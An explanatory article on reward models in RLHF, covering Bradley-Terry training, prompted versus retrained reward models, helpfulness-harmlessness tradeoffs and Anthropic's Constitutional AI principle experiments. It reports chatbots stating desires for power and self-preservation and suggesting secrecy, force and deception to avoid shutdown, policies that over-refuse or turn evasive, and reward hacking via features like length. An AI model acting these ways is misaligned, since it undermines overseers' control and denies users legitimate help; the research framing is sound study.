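# Single-attribute and general-purpose reward models, and whether changing the prompt can replace retraining

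## What a reward model scores and three ways to change its objective

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that takes a request and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. A second language model, the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

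What a reward model's score measures depends on what the labellers were asked to compare, which could be harmlessness alone or overall quality. Since about 2023, some reward models have also taken a written instruction describing what to reward. When the objective changes, do developers have to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, or can they just change the instruction?

### From pairs of answers to a trained policy

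Each training example holds a request x, the answer the labeller chose and the answer the labeller rejected. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number, r(x, y). They then fit the model to the data under the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from a 1952 statistics paper. It holds that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

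P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1.2 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

A pair that the model ranks correctly by 1.2 adds 0.26 to the total. The same gap in the wrong direction adds 1.46.

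The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, points out that a score such as −14.5 therefore means something only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same request. A large gap doesn't imply that one answer is much better, because the gap measures how much labellers agree. If 77 labels in 100 favour one answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.2, whether those labellers felt strongly or barely cared.

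In the second stage, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the quantity to maximise as the average reward minus λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the policy and π_ref is the same model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from π_ref, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The penalty is partly a guard against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score through features that do not make its answers better, such as length. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

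### One attribute or overall quality

A single-attribute reward model scores one attribute, such as harmlessness or brevity, while a general-purpose reward model scores overall quality across many attributes and kinds of task.

Suppose a customer tells a broadband company that the light on their router has turned red. Answer A tells the customer to unplug the router for thirty seconds, and to phone if the light is still red after five minutes. Answer B gives the same advice, then explains what the red light means, how to test the cable, where to look up local outages and why a factory reset should be the last resort. Both answers are correct, but A should rank first in the company's help chat, where people want to get back online, and B should rank first in a course that trains new technicians. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) draws a similar contrast between a customer service chatbot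 and a research assistant, and argues that the same answers to the same request should earn quite different rewards in the two settings.

When a general-purpose reward model is trained on comparisons from both departments, its input doesn't show which department each comparison came from. If the labels split evenly, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the score gap between A and B to zero. If 70 percent of the labels favour B, the gap settles at about 0.85 in B's favour, for both the help chat and the course. A brevity reward model ranks the two answers correctly for the help chat, but it would probably score a bare "restart it" above both. Training against that score alone would push the policy towards answers like that.

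### Where an operator prompt enters

Whoever runs the reward model can supply the missing information in an operator prompt, which is text describing what to reward. The score r(x, y) then becomes r(p, x, y), where p is the prompt. A principle is one written criterion, such as "prefer the shorter of two correct answers", and an operator prompt can contain several.

How the operator prompt enters a reward model depends on the kind of model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, separates scalar reward models, which output a number directly, from generative ones, which write a judgment in words. A scalar reward model reads the operator prompt as extra input before the position where it outputs the score. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) inserts a line of judging principles between the answer and the score, and its input is otherwise the same as an ordinary reward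 model's. Wang and colleagues append a sentence asking whether the answer satisfies a named principle, allow only Yes or No as a reply, and take the log-probability of Yes minus that of No as the reward. This requires generating only one token, and the reward can be interpreted on its own because the two probabilities sum to nearly one. A reward of 1.2, for example, means the model estimates a 77 percent probability that the answer satisfies the principle.

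In a generative reward model, the operator prompt is part of the instructions, and the model usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Lambert reproduces an early example, the judging prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and rules out length as an influence. Editing that list changes the objective. Yu and colleagues keep the general instructions fixed and pass in the principle, the request and the candidate answers as separate inputs. Their model returns its reasoning, a score from 1 to 5 for each answer, and a ranking.

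The user's request goes to both the policy and the reward model, whereas the operator prompt goes only to the reward model. In the NVIDIA experiments, the policy wrote its answers without seeing the principle that the reward model would apply to them. If that principle favors brevity, a policy trained this way learns to be brief without being asked. When a customer writes "briefly, please", brevity is part of the request, and a general-purpose reward model ought to count it as part of answering well.

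Principles can also be used one step earlier, to create training data. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and a reward model is trained on the resulting labels. Sun and colleagues stress that the scores of such a reward model do not depend on any principle in its input. The principles affect the scores only through the labels, so editing them afterwards has no effect until someone relabels the pairs and retrains the model.

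### Three ways to reach a new objective

Suppose the broadband company has a working reward model and now wants shorter answers. It can rewrite the operator prompt, change the weights on the attribute scores it already has, or retrain the reward model on new preference data. In all three cases it must then retrain the policy or use best-of-N sampling instead, so the comparison below covers only the work of changing the reward model.

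| Route | New labels | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the operator prompt | None | No training; only the usual scoring | Writing and trying out the wording |
| Reweight attribute scores | None, if each attribute that matters already has a score | Almost none | Choosing and checking the weights |
| Retrain on new preference data | A fresh set of comparisons | One training run per objective | Mostly the collection of labels |

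The first route can greatly reduce the data needed. Yu and colleagues trained a policy for a new safety objective with one written principle and 2,000 requests, and collected no preference labels for it. Scoring may be slower, however. Wang and colleagues report that their scalar reward models take under 0.1 second per task and generative ones take over 10 seconds, a difference that matters when a training run needs many thousands of scores. Generative models that compare answers two at a time are slower still, since ranking ten answers can take 45 comparisons. Yu and colleagues avoid this by ranking the whole list in one call.

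Examples can replace the instruction. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a handful of sample preferences in its input. As the share of samples favouring a reply over a refusal rose from 0 to 100 percent, the model became more accurate on requests that should get a reply and less accurate on those that should get a refusal, with no change to its weights. This method needs far fewer labels than retraining.

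Reweighting changes how much each reward model's score counts toward a weighted sum. Suppose one reward model gives answers A and B brevity scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and another gives them thoroughness scores of 0.4 and 1.9. With a weight of 0.9 on brevity and 0.1 on thoroughness, A leads by 1.2. If the weights are swapped, B leads by 1.2. However, Bradley-Terry scores from separate models share no common scale. If 95 percent of labellers agree on which answer is shorter and only 60 percent on which is more thorough, the fitted score gaps are about 2.9 and 0.4, so equal weights give brevity about seven times the influence. Some designs learn the weights. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one in which a component called a gating network sets the weights for each request, combining scores for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and other attributes. This adapts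 the mixture to what the user asked, which may not be what the operator wants. Reweighting also can't add an attribute that nobody has scored, such as whether an answer is easy to follow when read aloud over the phone.

Retraining is the expensive option, more because of labels than hardware. Wang and colleagues report using 30 node-hours to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, on nodes of eight H100 processors, and 864 node-hours to train the policy. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI used 33,207 human preference annotations for InstructGPT and Meta used 1,418,091 for LLaMA-2-Chat. They note that Meta collected its annotations weekly over five rounds so that the reward model kept up with the changing policy. Those totals are for general-purpose models, and a narrow objective such as brevity would presumably need fewer annotations. AI-made labels have since lowered the cost. Yu and colleagues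 produced the equivalent of 173,000 preference pairs without human annotators.

Discussions of avoiding retraining often confuse two kinds of training. The first is done once and teaches a principle-following reward model to score answers against whatever principle its input contains. In the NVIDIA work, this took 24 node-hours for the scalar version and 512 for the generative one, along with 33,000 training examples distilled from human feedback. The second is retraining for a particular objective, which is repeated every time the objective changes. At the NVIDIA rates, ten objectives would take about 300 node-hours of Bradley-Terry training and ten sets of labels, while a single scalar principle-following model would take 24 node-hours and one set. *AdaPRA* (2026), which concerns the scoring of data-science agents, classes its own system as principle-following because its rubrics are supplied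 as input rather than learned in training. Some methods skip even the one-off training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward built from a rubric and a set of executable checks for each request, with no human preference labels and no separately trained reward model. "Prompting" can therefore mean instructing either a model trained to follow scoring principles or an ordinary language model, and success with one is weak evidence about the other.

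### What a fair test needs

To show that prompting matches retraining, an experimenter has to compare a prompted reward model with a retrained one that is otherwise nearly the same, because some other difference can easily decide the result.

The most obvious such difference is the base model, the language model from which a reward model starts. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several bases under controlled conditions. In mathematics, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. If a prompted reward model beats a retrained one built on a different base, its entire lead may come from the base.

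The objective must also be new to the prompted reward model. If its training data included labels for brevity, prompting it for brevity tests recall of that training. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, trained on 150 and kept 50 for testing. This is the right approach, but the test principles are probably closer to the training set than an objective written by someone else would be, because the same people wrote both sets in the same five categories.

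The baseline has to be a dedicated reward model trained on labels for the same objective. Beating a general-purpose reward model that never received the objective in any form shows only that the instruction carried information. The source of the labels also matters, because a dedicated reward model trained on labels from a prompted language model largely reproduces that model's judgments, and a tie between the two is to be expected.

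Most studies report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher (chance is 50 percent). This is easy to measure, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that correctly puts A ahead of B by 0.01 is as accurate as one that puts A ahead by 1.2 on the same scale, but it gives the policy far less to learn from. Razin and colleagues analyzed this effect using reward variance, the spread of scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time about tenfold. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. The second proof assumes a much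 simplified policy, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it. Generative reward models that score answers out of five seem especially prone to this problem, since many answers will tie.

The experimenter therefore has to train policies with both reward models and compare the results. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also warns that high accuracy on familiar data may not carry over to the policy. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. In reinforcement learning, however, where they tried 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, and results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were derived from different models. A fair test should therefore start both policies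 from the same checkpoint, which should be related in the same way to both reward models, and train them on the same requests. People, or a judge that took no part in the training, should then grade the answers against the stated objective, because training pushes each policy towards whatever its own reward model scores highly, including hacks.

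## Helpfulness and harmlessness: one reward model or two (Anthropic and Meta, 2022 and 2023)

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. A chatbot can avoid doing harm by refusing every request, but then it is useless, and if it grants every request it will eventually help someone do damage. A developer who wants to reward both qualities has to decide whether to train one reward model or two. Anthropic used a single reward model for both in 2022. A year later, Meta cited Anthropic's results and trained two reward models, one for each quality.

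### Anthropic's two datasets

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked one. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or help with writing, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmlessness.

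The team trained reward models (the paper calls them preference models) in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The training data ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10 percent. Each mix had 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain the results. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance on the other kind, so they must have learned to prefer the wrong replies there. For example, in a conversation about robbing a bank, the reply with the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful.

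Bai and colleagues plotted these accuracies but didn't give exact figures in the text. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) provide some in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, a rerun on the same Anthropic data. They trained 54 small reward models, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. On an easy set of general chat comparisons, the helpfulness models picked the right answer 87 percent of the time and the harmlessness models 18 percent. On requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, the harmlessness models were right 6 percent of the time.

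In Anthropic's experiments, reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data mostly learned to favour helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. The proportions of the two kinds of data mattered less in larger models. The researchers also kept the data fixed and varied the weight on the harmlessness part of the loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5 percent in the 52-billion-parameter one. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model may in effect classify the request first and then score the reply by the standard for that class, which a larger model would do more reliably. Mixing the data had a small drawback, in that people agreed with the model's preferences slightly more often than the gaps between its scores predicted.

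Some objectives don't conflict like this. When the same team added comparisons of summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, large reward models trained on the mix did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

It is still uncertain how far increasing model size removes the conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed reward models often did worse than the specialists. Even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero, which would tend to slow the training of a policy. They traced the problem to shared neurons. Nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among the most active for harmlessness, and copying these neurons' activity from the two specialists into the mixed model pushed it in opposite directions. But these models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, whose largest members have under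 2 billion parameters, and Anthropic's results would predict the most interference in models this small. There is less evidence on stronger models, but *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that among the strongest ones, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, and vice versa.

### The exchange rate between two attributes

When two attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a reward model with a single output has to trade one off against the other. Nobody specifies explicitly how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm. The model learns this from the labels, and after training the tradeoff is stored in its weights.

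Suppose someone says they are locked out of their house and asks how to pick the lock. Answer A explains how, and answer B recommends a locksmith. Labellers judging helpfulness favour A strongly enough to produce a score gap of 2.0, while labellers judging harmlessness favour B by 1.0. If a developer pools equal numbers of the two kinds of label, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives a gap of 0.30 in favour of A. If 80 percent of the labels concern harmlessness, the gap is 0.44 in favour of B. Which answer scores higher therefore depends on the mix of labels, and reversing the ranking means retraining the reward model.

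If helpfulness and harm are scored separately, by two reward models or by one model with two outputs, A leads by 2.0 − w, where w is the weight on harm. Whoever combines the scores can then reverse the ranking by moving w past 2. The two goals still conflict, so someone has to choose w and may choose badly.

This example is harder for a single reward model than Anthropic's data was, because it gives one request both kinds of label. Anthropic's labels came from separate conversations, so a model that can tell a request about a robbery from one about a cover letter can apply a different rate to each. That would explain why size helped. A single model's rate is hardest to predict for requests like the lock-picking one, which could belong to either dataset.

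Anthropic's policies also showed that a reward model can rank pairs well and still produce a badly balanced chatbot. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues argued that this happened because a reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores very well on a harmful request, whereas being helpful is hard. The policy's harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range found in the training comparisons, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary part of the range.

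The way workers labelled harm made this worse. They always picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there, so the data held few examples of a very good answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly fixed the imbalance by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness requests during reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore also set the balance through the mix of requests, even with a single reward model. The resulting policies were much less harmful than policies trained for helpfulness alone, although workers who judged only helpfulness still preferred the helpfulness-only policies.

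### Meta's two reward models

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the researchers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. A single model would have to choose the better answer and also tell adversarial requests from safe ones, and the researchers thought two models would make each job easier. Collecting the comparisons separately also let them give annotators specific guidelines for each quality. They dropped any safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

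Meta trained both models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness data plus samples from its safety data and from public datasets. The safety model used Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with about 10 percent helpfulness data mixed in. The added helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, because a model trained only on harm would have little basis for choosing between them.

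| Reward model | Meta helpfulness test | Meta safety test | Anthropic helpfulness test | Anthropic harmlessness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |

Each model scored higher on its own subject, as Meta expected, but the margins were uneven. The safety model was 7 points behind on Meta's helpfulness test and almost 17 behind on Anthropic's, while the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on Meta's safety test. The helpfulness model had also been trained on plenty of safety data, so it is close to the single mixed model that Meta decided against. The comparison would have been more convincing with a third model trained on all the data.

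But the averages understate the specialist's advantage on the clearest cases. On the safety pairs where annotators had called one answer "significantly better", the safety model was right 94.3 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9 percent, so their error rates were 5.7 and 10.1 percent. These are the cases a developer would least want to get wrong.

To train the policy, Meta had to turn the two scores back into one. Both lie between 0 and 1. Writing R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, the rule was:

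reward = R_s, if the request carries a safety tag or R_s is below 0.15

reward = R_h, otherwise

Meta's team had tagged requests that might draw an unsafe answer. These tags mattered a great deal because the 0.15 threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe answers on Meta's safety test, although 89 percent of the answers that scored below it were unsafe. The team then applied a logit function to the resulting score, rescaled it, and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

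This rule switches between the two scores instead of taking a weighted sum. On a tagged request, it uses only the safety score, so a slightly safer answer beats a far more useful one, except to the extent that the safety model learned to value usefulness from the 10 percent of its data that was about helpfulness. On an untagged request, it uses only the helpfulness score unless the safety score is below 0.15. The rule can also favor the wrong answer near the threshold. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives 0.14, while a safe but useless answer to the same request, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, receives 0.05, so the unsafe answer wins. Meta could have fixed this by editing one line of the rule, which is the practical benefit of keeping the scores separate.

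### Safe RLHF: harm as a constraint

A fixed rule or weight applies throughout training, but a policy that starts out dangerous may need a heavier penalty at first than it does later. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) adjusted the weight automatically during training. Annotators at Peking University's data partner marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.0 percent on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when annotators gave a single overall preference.

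The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" C on the harmlessness rankings. Unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the cost model needs a meaningful zero, so its loss has an extra term that pushes harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. The training goal is then to make the average of R as high as possible while keeping the average of C, plus a margin d, at or below zero. A multiplier λ enforces the limit. (In this method λ is the weight on harm, and β is the weight on the KL penalty.) Each round of the update works as follows:

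1. The policy writes answers to a batch of requests.
2. The reward model and the cost model score every answer. The algorithm subtracts half of the KL penalty from R and adds the other half to C.
3. The algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with a high value of (R − λC) / (1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the step steady, and splitting the KL penalty in two keeps its pull the same whatever λ is.
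4. A running average of recent costs gives an estimate of J, the average of C plus d. If J is positive, the policy is too harmful.
5. The algorithm updates the multiplier by ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · J, where α is a step size. It then returns to the first step.

If λ starts at 1, helpfulness and harm each have half of the total weight. With α = 0.1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, a J of 2 raises ln λ by 0.2 and λ to 1.22, so harm's share rises to 55 percent. A J of −2 lowers λ to 0.82 and harm's share to 45 percent. Because the update is applied to ln λ, λ can never turn negative and start rewarding harm.

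The developer now chooses d, the limit on average harm, and training finds an exchange rate that meets it. A limit is probably easier to defend to other people than an exchange rate, but this one applies only to the average. If 90 answers have harm scores of −1 and 10 harmful answers have scores of 5, the average is −0.4, so the policy meets the limit when d is zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred every answer to meet the limit, but they used the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each answer will.

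They ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, collecting new labels each round and adding new adversarial requests from the second round on. In human ratings, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation set fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and helpfulness rose.

Two comparisons help assess whether the separate scores and the moving multiplier explain Safe RLHF's results. In one, the researchers took the answers from the first round, collected a single overall preference for each pair and ran ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Because this comparison changed both the labels and the training algorithm, it doesn't isolate the effect of separating helpfulness from harmlessness.

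In the other, they kept both models and used a fixed weight on harm, trying 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than the moving multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This is decent evidence, but the seven weights were widely spaced. In well-behaved problems of this kind, some fixed weight leads to the same solution as the constraint, so a weight they didn't try might have closed part of the gap.

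Later papers extend or modify the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that take images as well as text, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing it with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the policy's weights. It also lists successors that address the weakness of constraining only the average cost, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

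### One or several in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use both approaches. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the scores separate in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. Its safety reward model learned from answers to 106,000 requests, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe rather than compared with another. The dataset a request belongs to determines which reward applies. This resembles Meta's tags without the threshold, and the two scores never have to be weighed against each other on the same request.

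OpenAI also uses two scores, but applies both to the same answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training of GPT-5, in which the reward is h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with a written safety policy, each from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Because the scores are multiplied, the same small drop in safety lowers the reward more for a very helpful answer than for an unhelpful one.

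The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The higher score rewards the policy for the constructive refusals that models could not learn from Anthropic's 2022 data.

OpenAI tested the method on two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. The new version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the old one on the rest. Yuan and colleagues also changed the example answers that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplication alone.

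NVIDIA instead trained a single generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It was built on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on general preference data and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same method. As in Anthropic's 2022 work, one model learns the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in its weights, but NVIDIA's model is much larger. NVIDIA doesn't rely on the reward model alone for safety. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it also trained the policy on example answers that follow an explicit scheme for handling risky requests, and used a moderation classifier to filter out unsafe answers.

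Preference scores of either kind may also matter less than they did. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments, built largely around tasks whose results a program can check.

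## Five named traits against "what is best for humanity" (Anthropic, 2023)

Anthropic's chatbots learned from harmlessness labels to avoid insults and to refuse to help with crimes, but they still often showed subtler faults, such as writing that they wanted power or would resist a shutdown. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tried to train out these faults with reward models that learned from a language model's labels. One set of written principles named five traits to avoid. Another contained only nine ways of asking which answer was better for humanity. If the general set worked as well as the specific one, developers wouldn't have to foresee and name every fault.

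The five traits were stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and an insistence on having one's own identity. The desires are called "stated" because the researchers studied only the text that chatbots produce and took no position on whether chatbots want anything. When they asked a chatbot trained only for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, its suggestions included secrecy, force and deception.

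### How a principle becomes a label

The method is a version of Constitutional AI and has five steps:

1. A pretrained language model writes almost 20,000 questions for each trait, imitating examples from the researchers. One question asks whether it is wrong to turn off an AI without its approval.
2. A 6.4-billion-parameter chatbot, partly trained for helpfulness, writes two answers to every question.
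3. A 175-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning, called the feedback model, reads the question, both answers and one principle, picked at random from four that the researchers wrote for that trait. A typical principle asks which answer shows less desire for power and control. The probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to one, become the label.
4. A reward model learns to reproduce those probabilities by scoring each answer separately. Its input contains the question and the answer, but no principle.
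5. A policy trains against the reward model's scores.

Kundu and colleagues trained a single "trait model" on the pooled labels for all five traits. It is narrow but not strictly a single-attribute reward model, because its one score covers risk-seeking, desire for power and three other traits.

Because the labels are probabilities, the loss differs slightly from the usual Bradley-Terry one. If the feedback model gives A a probability of p, and Δ is A's score minus B's, then:

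loss = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

The loss is lowest when the gap Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the four principles for a trait would give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Each pair gets only one of these probabilities, but the average over many similar pairs is 0.65, so Δ settles at about 0.62. The reward model learns a blend of the four principles and can't afterwards score responses by just one of them. Anthropic mixed the principles on purpose because it had found in earlier work that this made reward models more robust than using a single principle.

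Kundu and colleagues also deliberately used a small chatbot to write the answers. Trait models did consistently worse when chatbots with 22 or 175 billion parameters wrote them. The researchers tentatively suggest that a small model's two answers differ more in meaning, while a large model's differ mainly in wording, so the labels for the large model's answers end up reflecting style. If so, a reward model can learn only about differences present in the answer pairs, even when the principle is well written.

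### Changing only the principles

The researchers trained two reward models on the good-for-humanity principles and compared them with the trait model.

| Reward model | Questions | Answers | Principles behind the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | About 98,800, on the five traits | Pairs from the 6.4B chatbot | Four for each trait |
| Special good-for-humanity | Same as the trait model | Same as the trait model | Nine about humanity |
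| General good-for-humanity | 97,706, on a wider range of traits | New pairs from the 6.4B chatbot | Nine about humanity |

The special model is the most informative of the three. It shares its questions and answers with the trait model, so any difference between their results must come from the principles. The general model also has different questions, so its results are harder to interpret.

The humanity principles were less general than the slogan "do what's best for humanity" suggests. Three of the nine are about whether the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests, goals or desires, which is close to what the trait tests measure. The questions also steered the training towards the subject of AI ambition, because even for the general model, the researchers started from the five traits, had a language model propose more, and generated questions about the longer list.

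All three reward models then took nine tests on subjects such as power, survival, shutdown, self-replication and keeping one's options open. Eight of the tests had 1,000 items and the survival test had 953. In a typical item, the chatbot is asked whether it would say that it ought to shape the world to serve its goals, and the reward model passes if it scores "No" above "Yes". Guessing would give 50 percent, or 45 percent on the survival test.

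The trait model did much better on these tests than Anthropic's older reward models, which were trained on human labels. The good-for-humanity models scored slightly lower than the trait model overall and nearly matched it on some traits. Their worst result was on self-identity, where they preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only tenuously connected to the good of humanity.

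Another reason is probably that wanting power over people is bad for humanity on almost any view, while whether a chatbot should talk about itself as a lasting individual is largely its developer's decision. One of the trait principles is to choose the answer that best fits the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that personal identity matters less than people suppose. Someone thinking about human welfare would be unlikely to arrive at that standard. Specific principles seem most useful for choices like this, where the developer wants one of several defensible behaviours.

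Larger reward models did much better. The researchers trained each kind at 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same labels. At 52 billion, the trait model did reasonably well on survival, power and risk but lagged on the other traits, and at 175 billion it improved sharply. The good-for-humanity models worked well on the trait tests only at 175 billion. Kundu and colleagues call this a phase transition, although the evidence is a single step between two sizes, one more than three times the other. The jump doesn't show how large a model must be to understand a principle, because only the 175-billion-parameter feedback model had read the principles. The threshold may also not hold for other model families, since the base model can matter more than size, as it did in Malik and colleagues' mathematics results.

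The ranking reversed on two broader tests. One had 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The other had 500 pairs of replies, chosen because four crowdworkers had independently agreed on which reply was less harmful. Both good-for-humanity models beat the best trait model on both tests. The general good-for-humanity model also beat the reward model trained on human helpfulness and harmlessness labels at identifying the less harmful reply, though its training included no labels about ordinary harmful requests.

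The trait model learned something beyond its five traits. It recognised statements expressing narcissism and psychopathy with acceptable accuracy, and on the 500 pairs it beat a reward model trained only for helpfulness. But as trait models got larger, they became better at the traits and less accurate on those 500 pairs. The special model avoided part of this drop with the same questions and answers, so the drop was at least partly due to the narrow wording of the trait principles.

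### Policies trained on the general principles

Kundu and colleagues trained three policies with reinforcement learning, none of which used the trait model as its reward model. The results compare the good-for-humanity principles with the harmlessness principles from the original Constitutional AI work, so they can't show whether five named traits or a general principle makes a better chatbot.

One policy was trained against the general good-for-humanity reward model. The second used a version of that reward model also trained on 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness. The third used a standard Constitutional AI reward model, trained on the same amount of helpfulness data and 97,706 comparisons labelled under the older harmlessness principles. All three policies started from the same partly trained 175-billion-parameter chatbot and were trained on the same prompts. Half of the prompts were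 ordinary requests for help, a quarter were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and a quarter were questions about traits.

With helpfulness data included, crowdworkers who chatted with both policies found the good-for-humanity policy as helpful as the standard one and nearly as harmless. This is the paper's best evidence for general principles, because the reward model had no labels for the requests designed to provoke harm.

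Without helpfulness data, the policy was as harmless as the standard one after 250 training steps, but then it became evasive. It often began its answers with "I am not designed to", and its helpfulness declined. Its harmlessness rating also declined, because crowdworkers were told to penalise evasion when both replies were harmless. An automated measure of harm that did not penalise evasion rated it the safest of the three. Bai and colleagues' early policies had a similar fault. Questions about power and survival give a feedback model little occasion to reward usefulness, even though a useful chatbot is presumably good for humanity.

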